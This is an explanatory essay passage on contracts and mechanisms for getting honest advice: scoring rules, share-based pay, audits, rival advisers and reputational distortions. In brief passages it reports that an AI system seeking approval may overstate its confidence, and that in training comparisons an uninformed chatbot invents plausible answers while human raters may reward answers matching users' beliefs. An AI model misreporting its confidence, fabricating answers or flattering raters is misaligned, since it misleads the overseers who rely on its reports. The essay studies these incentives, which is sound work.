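This repair depends on having a safe alternative whose value everyone knows. Suppose instead that the firm will build whichever of two designs has the better forecast. The adviser believes that the first has a 60% chance of success and the second 10%. If it reports honestly, the firm builds the first design and the adviser expects a payment of 0.76. If it reports 5% for the first and 10% for the second, the firm builds the second and the adviser expects 0.91. The adviser gains from the lie because the quadratic rule pays more on average when the outcome is easier to predict, and the second design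 will very likely fail. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) cites a 2010 proof by Othman and Sandholm that no symmetric scoring rule, one that treats success and failure alike, can solve the problem when the firm always picks the option with the best forecast.

### Shares in the project

Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, work out which payments do solve it. Their firm always follows the recommendation and sees only what happens next. Let m be the average gain that the adviser predicts for the firm, and y the gain that the firm goes on to make. Apart from some extreme cases, pay must take the form

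(number of shares) × y − (price of those shares)

where both the number and the price may depend on m, and the number cannot be negative.

If two projects had the same expected gain for the firm but one paid the adviser more, the adviser would still recommend that one even if its expected gain were slightly lower. Projects with equal expected gains must therefore pay the adviser equally, however much they differ in other ways. The firm can get an honest estimate of the expected gain, but it cannot also reward the adviser for forecasting the project's risk without distorting the recommendation. Pay must also rise in a straight line with the firm's gain. If large gains earned disproportionately more, the adviser would favour gambles, and if pay fell as the firm's gain rose, the adviser would profit from failure.

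Suppose each share pays 1 for every unit the firm gains, and the price of a share starts at zero and rises steadily by 1 for each share bought. An adviser who expects a gain of 4 buys 4 shares, which cost 8 and are worth 16, for an expected profit of 8. Buying either 2 or 6 shares would reduce that profit to 6. A project with an expected gain of 5 would bring the adviser an expected profit of 12.5, so the adviser recommends the better project, and the number of shares it buys shows how good it thinks that project is. If the firm needs only the recommendation, it can give the adviser a fixed number of shares without asking for a forecast.

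An adviser paid with a share of a project also bears a share of its losses. If a plant gains or loses 100, an adviser with a 10% share owes the firm 10 when the plant fails. Oesterheld and Conitzer note in *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems* that limited liability rules out such contracts. The firm could add a fixed fee of 10, so that the adviser gets 20 if the plant succeeds, 10 if it isn't built and nothing if it fails. But then even an adviser who knows nothing can collect 10 by advising against every plant. The fee must also cover the adviser's share of the worst possible loss, and that loss may be far larger than any likely gain.

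An adviser who already has the findings and no other interest in the decision needs only a tiny share, so the fee is tiny. The cost becomes serious when the share also has to cover the adviser's work.

The firm can avoid Oesterheld and Conitzer's condition by sometimes trying an option that it would normally reject, a method they attribute to Yiling Chen, Ian Kash and colleagues. If the firm does this one time in 20, it multiplies the adviser's score by 20 on those occasions. The adviser then earns as much on average as if the firm tested every forecast, and is therefore honest about every option. But the firm must occasionally build a plant that it expects to fail, and must promise very large payments when it does.

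Competition between forecasters is another solution. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) considers a case where two or more forecasters compete for a fixed total reward, and a firm judges each option by the most favourable forecast it receives for that option. The firm chooses the best option in every equilibrium. A forecaster cannot gain by steering the firm towards a predictable failure, because its rivals can predict that failure too.

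### Raising the bar

So far the adviser has cared about the decision only because it affects the adviser's pay. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) studies an adviser that also wants approval for its own sake. One application is an artificial intelligence system that reports its confidence before it gets permission to act. The paper assumes that somebody eventually scores the report whether or not the principal approves.

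Suppose the firm uses the quadratic rule and wants to approve projects with at least a 60% chance of success, and that approval is worth 0.04 points of score to the adviser. If the firm approves every report of 0.6 or more, an adviser who believes the chance is 0.4 lowers its expected score by 0.2², or 0.04, by reporting 0.6. Any adviser whose belief is above 0.4 therefore gets the project approved.

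The firm can fix this by raising the bar to 0.8. An adviser who believes 0.6 is then just willing to claim 0.8, and one with a lower belief is not. The firm approves exactly the projects it wants, even though every adviser with a belief between 0.6 and 0.8 reports 0.8. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that such a bar exists for every strictly proper scoring rule (one under which any misreport lowers expected pay), provided approval isn't worth too much to the adviser. In this example, the limit is 0.16. Above that, an adviser who believes 0.6 would gain from approval even by claiming certainty, so no bar is high enough.

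*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) instead keeps the forecast honest by changing the adviser's pay to cancel out their interest in the decision. Here, the firm could charge the adviser 0.04 for each approval. Either method requires the firm to know how much approval is worth to the adviser.

### Paying for the effort of finding out

*Delegated Expertise* (Demski and Sappington, 1987) named the problem of paying an adviser who starts out knowing no more than the firm and has to work to learn more. The firm doesn't see the work or the findings, so its payments have to give the adviser a reason both to do the work and to report the findings honestly.

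In the first example, careful study costs the adviser 10, raises its accuracy from 50% to 90%, and is worth 40 to the firm. The table shows the cheapest contract in four cases.

| What the firm learns | Can it fine the adviser? | Cheapest contract | Average pay | Firm keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth about every plant | Yes | 12.5 if right, −12.5 if wrong | 10 | 30 |
| The truth about every plant | No | 25 if right, 0 if wrong | 22.5 | 17.5 |
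| Only about plants it builds | Yes | 25 after success, 0 if not built, −25 after failure | 10 | 30 |
| Only about plants it builds | No | 50 after success, 25 if not built, 0 after failure | 35 | 5 |

When the firm can impose fines, it pays only the cost of the study and reaches the first best. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2022) prove this in *Buying Opinions* for a risk-neutral adviser who can choose any kind of investigation, as long as everyone eventually learns the state. The result holds even if the adviser can quit after seeing what it has found.

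Without fines, the adviser earns more than its work costs because it could guess and still be right half the time. This surplus costs the firm nothing extra if the adviser's outside option is good enough. In the second row, the adviser keeps 12.5 after paying for its study, but the firm would have to offer that much anyway if the adviser could earn 12.5 elsewhere. Whitmeyer and Zhang find more generally that, with two possible states, the firm reaches the first best unless it asks the adviser to learn too much relative to the cost of learning and the outside option.

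The contract in the last row gives the adviser a quarter share of the plant plus a fixed fee of 25. The firm pays 12.5 more than in the second row because it cannot check a recommendation to stop. It has to pay well for that recommendation, or the adviser would never make it. It then has to pay even more for a success so that the adviser doesn't recommend stopping every project without studying it.

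The contract in the second row is a bet on whether the plant will succeed. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020) finds that a rule of this kind motivates effort best if effort is all or nothing and payments must stay within fixed limits. Economists call it V-shaped because the adviser's expected pay is lowest at the prior and rises in a straight line as its belief moves away from the prior in either direction. The quadratic rule motivates effort poorly by comparison, because an adviser who does no work can report 0.5 and collect three-quarters of the maximum payment. To get careful study, the firm would have to multiply the quadratic payments by 62.5 and would pay about 57 on average, which is more than the advice is worth.

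An adviser may have to investigate for some time without knowing when it will find anything. Li and Libgober show that paying the adviser based on how well a single final report matches the truth motivates as much effort as any contract in three cases: when failing to find evidence reveals nothing, when any evidence would settle the question, or when evidence could point only one way. In other cases, the firm may do better to ask for reports along the way and lower the rewards over time.

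All these contracts require the firm to know roughly what the study costs and how much it reveals. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a firm that knows neither. They measure how far below the first best each contract could leave the firm, and find that with one adviser the safest contract pays the adviser half the profit. In the example, the adviser would do the study and the firm would keep 20. The firm falls furthest short when the study costs the adviser nothing, because it gives away half the study's value needlessly, and when the study costs slightly more than half its value, because the adviser doesn't do it. With n advisers, the safest contract pays each of them 1/(n + 1) of the profit.

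Real contracts often tie the adviser's pay to what the principal does rather than to the truth, which may never become clear. Whitmeyer and Zhang mention baseball scouts who earn a bonus if a player they recommended makes the team, and recruiters who earn a fraction of a new employee's salary. The club or employer makes its own assessment before deciding, which serves as a check on the advice. But such a contract cannot motivate every kind of investigation, and it may leave the adviser with more profit. It can also distort the principal's decision, since saying yes costs extra.

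A principal who cannot use money can choose the adviser instead. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues, 2022) describes a president appointing a minister to choose between two policies. Both want the right policy, which is worth 1 to each of them, and the minister can learn which one it is, but doing so lowers his own payoff by 0.3. A minister who thinks the policies equally likely to be right gains 0.5 by finding out, so he investigates, while one who is already 90% sure would gain only 0.1 and does not. If ministers can also choose what to investigate, a president who leans towards one policy does best with a minister who leans the same way, but less strongly.

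### Rewarding early bad news

An agent often learns that a project is going badly before the principal does. In *Is no news bad news?*, Levitt and Snyder (1997) examine what the principal must give up to get the agent to say so. In their model, the agent first chooses how hard to work, then privately learns the chance of success and reports it to the principal, who may cancel the project.

Suppose a manager with no savings is developing a product for the firm, and hard work costs him 10. Partway through, he learns whether the product is promising (a 90% chance of success), doubtful (50%) or hopeless (10%). If he has worked hard, the probabilities of these three findings are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If he has coasted, they are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6.

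If the firm never cancels a product, it pays 25 after a success and nothing after a failure. It can also get the manager's early warning at no extra cost, because his pay doesn't depend on what he reports. Levitt and Snyder show that the warning is free whenever the principal's response to it leaves the project's result unchanged, such as when the firm uses it to line up another product.

Cancelling the product is different, because a manager who gives a warning loses the chance of a bonus. The firm has to pay him at least as much for the warning as he could expect to earn by keeping quiet.

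| Products the firm cancels | Pay after success | Pay for an early warning that leads to cancellation | Pay after failure | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | – | 0 | 18.5 |
| Hopeless | 25 | 2.5 | 0 | 18.5 |
| Hopeless and doubtful | 50 | 25 | 0 | 39 |

The manager earns more by giving a warning than by letting the product fail, but less than he would from a success. The cost jumps in the last row because the firm cannot tell a doubtful product from a hopeless one once it has cancelled both. A manager with a hopeless product can call it doubtful and collect 25. He is most likely to have a hopeless product if he coasted, so the warning payment rewards coasting, and the firm has to double the bonus for success to offset it. (Levitt and Snyder let the chance of success take any value, and in their model even a few cancellations raise the cost of getting the agent to work hard.)

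Suppose a success gains the firm 100 and a failure loses it 120. A doubtful product then loses 10 on average, and one product in five is doubtful. Cancelling doubtful products would therefore save the firm an average of 2, but it would add 20.5 to the manager's pay. The firm does better by promising to cancel only hopeless products and let doubtful ones run at a loss.

Once the manager has admitted that a product is doubtful, however, the firm will want to cancel it. If the firm cannot commit to keeping the product, it must either pay an average of 39 or do without early warnings. Without warnings, failed products cost it about 12 on average, which is less than the 20.5 in extra pay, so here the firm would rather not ask. Levitt and Snyder likewise find that a principal who cannot commit may give up on early warnings entirely.

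### Paying after failure

Unlike the manager in that example, who needed a reason to stop bad projects, the adviser who avoided judgement by recommending inaction needs a reason to propose good ones. *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich, 2025) shows that paying the adviser when the plant fails is cheaper than paying a bonus for success.

Suppose the firm wants the adviser to recommend any plant with at least a 60% chance of success. An adviser who is exactly 60% confident fears for its reputation, so it needs an expected payment of 3 to recommend building, even after counting its own stake in the plant. The firm can provide this by paying 5 if the plant succeeds, since 0.6 × 5 = 3, or 7.5 if it fails, since 0.4 × 7.5 = 3.

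The firm has to make the same offer to advisers who are more than 60% confident, although they need less persuasion or none. Suppose the advisers who recommend building are 80% confident on average. Then 80% of their plants succeed, so success pay costs the firm 0.8 × 5 = 4 per recommendation, while failure pay costs 0.2 × 7.5 = 1.5.

In general, let c be the threshold, D the shortfall at that threshold and a the average confidence of the advisers who recommend building. The two costs per recommendation are:

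- Failure pay: D × (1 − a)/(1 − c)
- Success pay: D × a/c

Because a is always greater than c, failure pay costs less than D and success pay costs more. This is because success pay goes mostly to confident advisers who would have recommended building anyway, while failure pay goes more often to doubtful advisers, whose advice the firm wants to change. The argument holds even if the adviser doesn't dislike risk.

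Firms may find it hard to justify paying someone after a failure. Lukyanov and colleagues point out that the payment could be severance protection, or a promise not to reduce an adviser's responsibilities because an approved project failed. If there is a limit on what the firm can pay after failure, it should pay up to that limit and make up the rest with a bonus for success. With a limit of 5 in the example, the firm would add a success bonus of about 1.67, and the total cost would be 2.33 per recommendation.

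The firm should leave some of the excess caution in place. At the efficient threshold, the least promising plant that the adviser recommends just breaks even, so losing it costs the firm nothing, while a slightly higher threshold saves money on pay. In the paper's numerical example, the efficient threshold is 0.50, the adviser's threshold without extra pay is about 0.525, and the best contract lowers it to about 0.508. Failure pay costs 39% less than success pay in this example, but the excess caution was small to begin with.

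An adviser who is sure a plant will fail could collect the whole 7.5 by recommending it. Lukyanov and colleagues avoid this by assuming the adviser has its own stake in success, large enough relative to its career concerns that it always prefers a more promising project. They also assume the adviser doesn't know its own ability, and cite earlier work in which advisers who do know it take too many risks. The cost advantage may disappear if the firm can freely lower the adviser's base salary to recover what it pays after failures.

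Their adviser also receives its information without having to study. If it did have to study, failure pay would reward it for recommending building without doing so. In the contract that paid 50, 25 and 0, for each unit the firm added to the payment after failure, it would have to add a unit to the other two payments to keep the adviser studying. Failure pay therefore suits advisers the firm can count on to be diligent.

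The paper's most restrictive assumption is that the firm commits in advance to follow every recommendation to take the risk. Some investment committees and product-launch rules work this way. If the firm could overrule the adviser, the adviser would have to consider how the firm would interpret the advice, a problem the paper doesn't address.

The firm can commit to a review that vetoes some bad plants before they are built. Suppose the reviewer never vetoes a good plant. If other employers learn about a veto, it hurts the adviser's reputation exactly as much as a failed plant would, because both show that the adviser recommended a bad plant. If the firm keeps the veto confidential, outsiders cannot tell a vetoed plant from one that the adviser never recommended, so the adviser risks less by recommending a plant.

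Both kinds of review also spare the adviser its share of the loss on a blocked plant, so it needs less extra pay. Confidential review reduces that pay more, but this advantage lasts only while the adviser is still too cautious. In the numerical example, with the threshold at its best level, the adviser needs no extra pay once a confidential review catches about 5% of bad projects, or a transparent one about 7%. If the review catches many more than that, the adviser becomes too willing to recommend risks and the firm has to pay it to be cautious, which can make confidential review cost more than transparent review.

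## Independent checks on an agent's reports

When an agent can falsify the record or prevent a test, the firm needs evidence that the agent did not supply. It might get this from a spot check, an auditor, a rival adviser or its own knowledge.

### How often to check

When a plant was late, the construction manager with no savings could pay 15 for false papers, collect his bonus of 25, and gain 10. If the firm visits a random share p of the plants reported as on time and withholds the bonus from any manager it catches, false papers bring him an average bonus of 25 × (1 − p). He no longer profits from buying them once p reaches 0.4, because the average bonus is then no more than the 15 they cost.

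More generally, let g be what the agent gains from an undetected lie and L what a caught liar loses, both compared with telling the truth. A lie is unprofitable if

p ≥ g/(g + L)

Here g is 10 and L is the 15 spent on papers. If the firm could also fine a caught manager 75, it would need to visit only 10% of plants instead of 40%. Without the fine, it would need to visit 50% if its inspectors missed one fake in five.

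A manager with no savings cannot pay a fine, but the firm can reward honesty instead. Suppose it pays 18.75 for a claim it doesn't check and 50 for one that a visit confirms. If it visits one plant in five, an honest manager still averages 25, while a dishonest one averages 15, which just covers the price of the papers. The firm has halved the number of visits at no extra cost, as long as the manager doesn't mind the risk.

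The firm doesn't need to visit plants whose managers admit to being late, because nobody gains by falsely admitting it. Robert Townsend reasoned similarly in a 1979 paper on loans where only the borrower sees the profits unless the lender pays to verify them. If the lender must fix in advance which reports to verify, the best contract resembles ordinary debt, in which the borrower repays a fixed sum and the lender investigates only borrowers who claim they can't pay. Townsend also noted that random checks could do better, and Mookherjee and Png later developed that case.

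Random checks can deter every lie only if the firm commits to them in advance. If no manager lies, the firm finds nothing when it visits, so once the reports are in, it would rather save the money. Suppose a visit costs 2.5 and catching a false claim saves 25. A firm that cannot commit will visit only if at least a tenth of the claims of punctuality are false. In equilibrium, managers therefore report about four in nine late plants as punctual, even though the firm visits 40% of the plants reported as punctual.

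### Who chooses the auditor

An inspector is also an agent, and may want to please whoever pays. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with high pollution potential must submit a yearly environmental audit by an auditor they choose and pay. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the state regulator, that changed this arrangement for about half of 473 plants, selected at random.

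The researchers assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Plants in the comparison group paid an average of about 24,000, less than a proper audit usually costs. Independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings at the treated plants. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these rechecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

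Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked some plants in the comparison group. Auditors in that group did not expect the rechecks, which did not affect their pay.

| Measure | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Rechecked particulate readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
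| Excess of compliant readings in audits over rechecks, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. The rechecks rule out the possibility that plants were simply aiming to stay just under the limit. In the comparison group, 59% of the rechecked particulate readings exceeded the limit, but only 7% of the auditors' readings did. The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems reported higher pollution at the treated plants, so the result is not only due to selecting more honest auditors.

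About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at treated plants than at the others, with the largest reductions among the dirtiest plants. These plants had the most to lose from an accurate report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

A 20% chance of a recheck deters lying only if a caught liar loses at least four times what an undetected liar gains. The experiment specified no penalty in the first year, although auditors may have feared exclusion. The reform also reduced what an auditor could gain by lying, because a plant could no longer dismiss an honest auditor or withhold the fee. Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. It also cannot show that the reform would work where a regulator ignores bad reports.

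The colleges could expose the auditors' false readings because they took their own at the same outlets, usually within a couple of weeks. A reviewer with only the auditors' paperwork would have had nothing to compare it with.

### A second adviser with different interests

A firm that can't measure the answer itself may find another adviser who knows it. The consultant who wanted the plant 0.05 larger than the firm's ideal could use only three messages. Suppose a second consultant also knows the right size but wants the plant 0.05 smaller than the ideal. The first consultant publicly names a size, and the second may then propose a cut, but the firm accepts only cuts of 0.10 or more.

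If the right plant size is 0.40 and the first consultant reports it truthfully, the second would prefer 0.35. But the firm accepts only cuts of at least 0.10, and a cut to 0.30 would be no closer to 0.35, so the second leaves the figure alone. If the first reports 0.45, the size it wants, the second can cut the figure to 0.35. The first then ends up further from 0.45 than if it had told the truth. The rule fails only for plants too small to cut by 0.10.

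In *A Model of Expertise* (2001), Vijay Krishna and John Morgan found that when advisers speak in turn, consulting two with opposed biases always helps, and allowing a rebuttal can lead them to reveal the whole truth. Adding a second adviser never helps if both are biased in the same direction, because the second won't correct an exaggeration that suits their own bias. For the same reason, a second dentist who also profits from fillings is a poor check on the first.

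Hearing the advisers separately can help even if they share a bias. If both want a larger plant than the firm does, the firm can build the smaller of the two sizes they name. If one adviser is honest, the other can't raise the size by exaggerating and doesn't want to lower it. Both can therefore be honest, provided they haven't agreed on a figure beforehand.

When a decision has several parts, the firm can also ask each adviser about a part in which it has no stake. Suppose one consultant wants a larger plant but doesn't care when it opens, while another wants an early opening but doesn't care about size. The firm should ask the first about the date and the second about the size. Marco Battaglini generalised this idea in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (2002). He showed that two advisers can reveal everything if their biases point in different directions, however large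 those biases are.

All these arrangements assume that each adviser knows the truth independently and exactly. If their studies contain errors, honest advisers will sometimes disagree, and the firm cannot be sure whether a disagreement comes from a lie or a mistake. An adviser who has only read the other's study cannot check it.

### Paying advocates

Sometimes nobody knows the answer yet, and the firm needs people to look for evidence on both sides. Suppose there may be a reason to enlarge the planned plant and a reason to shrink it. A search for either costs 1 and succeeds 40% of the time. If both reasons turn up, they cancel out, so the firm should change the plan only if it finds just one. The firm can tie pay to its decision but not to the searching.

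A single adviser paid a bonus for any change of plan will stop after finding one reason, because it would lose the bonus if it found a second. If the bonus is for keeping the plan, the adviser has no reason to look for even one. So no payment based only on the decision will get one adviser to carry out both searches.

The firm can hire two advocates, paying one 4.17 if it enlarges the plant and the other 4.17 if it shrinks it. Each advocate gets paid if its own search succeeds and its opponent's fails, which happens 24% of the time, so each expects to earn 1. The firm pays an average of 2, which equals the cost of the searches.

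*Advocates* (1999), by Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole, explains why courts and other organisations hear from partisans. An advocate may hide evidence that hurts its own side, but its opponent is paid to find it. The principal does not need to know what evidence exists, but it must be able to recognise genuine evidence. If advocates can forge documents, hearing both sides may not help the principal learn the truth.

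### Ranking advisers against each other

Two advisers with no stake in the decision may still compete to look better than each other. *Garbling an evaluation to retain an advantage* (Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez, 2023) compares advisers who care about their own reputations with advisers who care about their relative standing. In the model, some advisers are always right, the rest have useful but imperfect evidence, and each adviser knows which kind it is.

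Suppose success and failure are equally likely, and imperfect advisers are right 60% of the time. One adviser has a reputation of 0.80 and the other 0.40. The firm expects honest advice but doesn't learn the outcome, so it can only compare the advisers' recommendations.

| Recommendations | Stronger adviser's reputation | Weaker adviser's reputation | Stronger adviser's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
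| Agree | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Disagree | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.86 |

Disagreement hurts both advisers, so neither wants it if the firm judges them separately. But it hurts the adviser with the weaker reputation far more, because the firm assumes the other is probably right. If the advisers each want the largest share of the total, the one with the better reputation wants to disagree. When its evidence is imperfect, it recommends the opposite of what that evidence suggests, because the other adviser's recommendation will probably match the evidence.

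With these figures, the adviser with the better reputation is honest only if the firm learns the truth at least 15% of the time. If imperfect advisers are right 80% of the time, this minimum rises to 19%, because better evidence also makes the rival's advice easier to predict. Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez find that evaluating the advisers separately keeps both honest whenever the firm has any chance of learning the truth. A fixed prize for the adviser with the better final reputation can also keep them honest, since the size of the lead then doesn't matter.

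### Telling an expert from a bluffer

*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) examines how a judge should choose between two advisers who both want only to be chosen. In the extreme case, one adviser knows the answer and the other knows nothing. The judge has some private knowledge, whereas Prendergast's analyst had partly overheard the boss's opinion.

The right plant size is again equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The expert knows it exactly, the bluffer does not, and the firm has a rough estimate with a known maximum error. In the best equilibrium for the firm, the expert tells the truth and the bluffer picks a size at random. The firm rejects any size too far from its estimate, which sometimes exposes the bluffer.

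| Largest possible error in the firm's own estimate | Chance that it chooses the bluffer | Chance that it learns the right size for certain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 21% | 58% |
| 0.50 | 33% | 33% |

When both advisers name plausible sizes, the firm can't tell which is the expert. If it tossed a coin, the bluffer would do best to name a moderate size, which is more likely to be close to the firm's estimate. The firm removes this advantage by favouring the size nearer to either end of the range. For example, when its estimate can be off by at most 0.25, it chooses the more extreme adviser up to 83% of the time. This doesn't lead the expert to exaggerate, because a false size is less likely to agree with what the firm knows.

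Ottaviani and Sørensen's adviser shaded its reports because its reward depended directly on the firm's opinion. Here, the reward depends on the firm's choice, which can go either way when the firm's opinion is evenly balanced. But if one adviser starts with a better reputation, the bluffer may again avoid naming extreme sizes. Suppose the firm thinks the first adviser is 60% likely to be the expert, and the firm's own estimate may be wrong by up to 0.25. If the first adviser is the bluffer, it names only sizes between 0.17 and 0.83.

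Hörner and Onuchic mainly apply their model to people comparing two chatbots' answers during training. One chatbot has access to the information it needs and the other can only produce something plausible. In the model, the informed chatbot answers truthfully and only the uninformed one invents answers. But this result depends on raters favouring the less expected answer when they can't tell which is right. Hörner and Onuchic cite Sharma and colleagues (2024), who showed that human preference data reward answers that match users' beliefs, which suggests that real raters often favour the more expected answer. The model shows that comparisons can support honesty, but not that they do so in current training.

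### Watching the decision as well as the result

More evidence can also make an agent less useful. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) distinguishes between seeing a decision's outcome and seeing the decision itself.

In a version of his example, a fund manager chooses each year between shares and bonds, which are equally likely to do better. An able manager always recognises a good year for shares but can only guess in other years, and a weak manager always guesses. Able and weak managers are equally common, and neither kind knows which it is. Investors learn whether the choice was right. If they also see what the manager bought and expect him to follow his evidence, they judge him as follows:

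| Manager's choice | Reputation if shares do better | Reputation if bonds do better |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Bonds | 0 | 0.50 |

Choosing shares never gives the agent a worse reputation than choosing bonds, so he buys shares whatever his evidence suggests. As a result, he is right half the time, and investors learn nothing about his ability. If they see only whether he was right, he does best to follow his evidence. He is then right five times in eight, and his reputation rises to 0.60 after a success and falls to 0.33 after a failure.

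The informativeness principle does not apply to these investors, because they cannot write a contract that rewards their agent for each combination of choice and result. They can only respond by changing their opinion of him. They would be better off promising not to look at his choices, even though they would learn more by looking once he has made an honest choice.

Seeing the choice does harm only when one choice is much stronger evidence of ability than the other. If able managers also recognised at least three-quarters of the good years for bonds, the manager could be honest even when investors saw his choices, and they would learn more about him. Prat also finds that watching decisions is safer when principals are more likely to see the consequences. He points out that governments with freedom of information laws often keep advice secret until they have carried out the decision.

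Josef Lakonishok and colleagues found in 1992 that pension funds appeared to do worse than mutual funds, even though professional investors monitor pension funds closely and discuss strategy with their managers. Prat notes that this is consistent with his model, but the evidence is indirect, and the two kinds of fund differ in other ways that could explain the gap.

### A second opinion that stops the project

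A firm may start a project on one adviser's recommendation and then ask someone else whether to continue. This can save money on bad projects, but it also prevents the firm from learning whether the first adviser was right. *When Second Opinions Hurt* (Liu and Sanyal, 2011) finds that weak advisers respond by recommending more projects.

Suppose good and bad projects are equally common. Starting a project costs 60, which the firm cannot recover. Finishing it brings in 100 if it is good and loses another 90 if it is bad. Strong advisers are always right, and weak ones are right 60% of the time. Advisers know which kind they are, but the firm thinks an adviser is equally likely to be strong or weak. The firm also gets a second opinion and cancels any project rated bad. This second opinion is right about every bad project but wrong about some good ones.

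| Share of good projects that the second opinion approves | How often a weak adviser reports a favourable finding | Firm's average gain per project considered |
|---|---|---|
| No second opinion | 67% | 4.0 |
| 80% | 88% | 2.4 |
| 83% | 87% | 3.5 |
| 90% | 82% | 6.3 |
| 100% | 67% | 10.0 |

Without a second opinion, weak advisers withhold a third of their favourable findings because a failed project would reveal that they are weak. If the second opinion approves 80% of good projects, a cancelled project leaves the adviser with a reputation of 0.30, since a strong adviser might have recommended a good project that the firm wrongly cancelled. Weak advisers therefore recommend more projects. Each extra project costs 60 to start and brings in only 48 on average, even though the firm cancels all the bad ones.

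Only second opinions of middling quality cause harm. At 80%, there is also an equilibrium in which the firm ignores the second opinion and still gains 4.0. At 83%, the firm can no longer credibly ignore it, because once it hears bad news, it does better to cancel. From about 84%, the savings on bad projects outweigh the cost of the weak advisers' extra recommendations.

A confidential review encourages an overcautious adviser in the same way, but here the advisers it encourages are those whose projects lose money. Liu and Sanyal suggest that the firm could give the decision to someone who cares less about failure and so will continue the project despite bad news. It could also try to find out how its cancelled projects would have turned out. If those outcomes always became known, even weak advisers would report honestly, and a second opinion could never leave the firm worse off.
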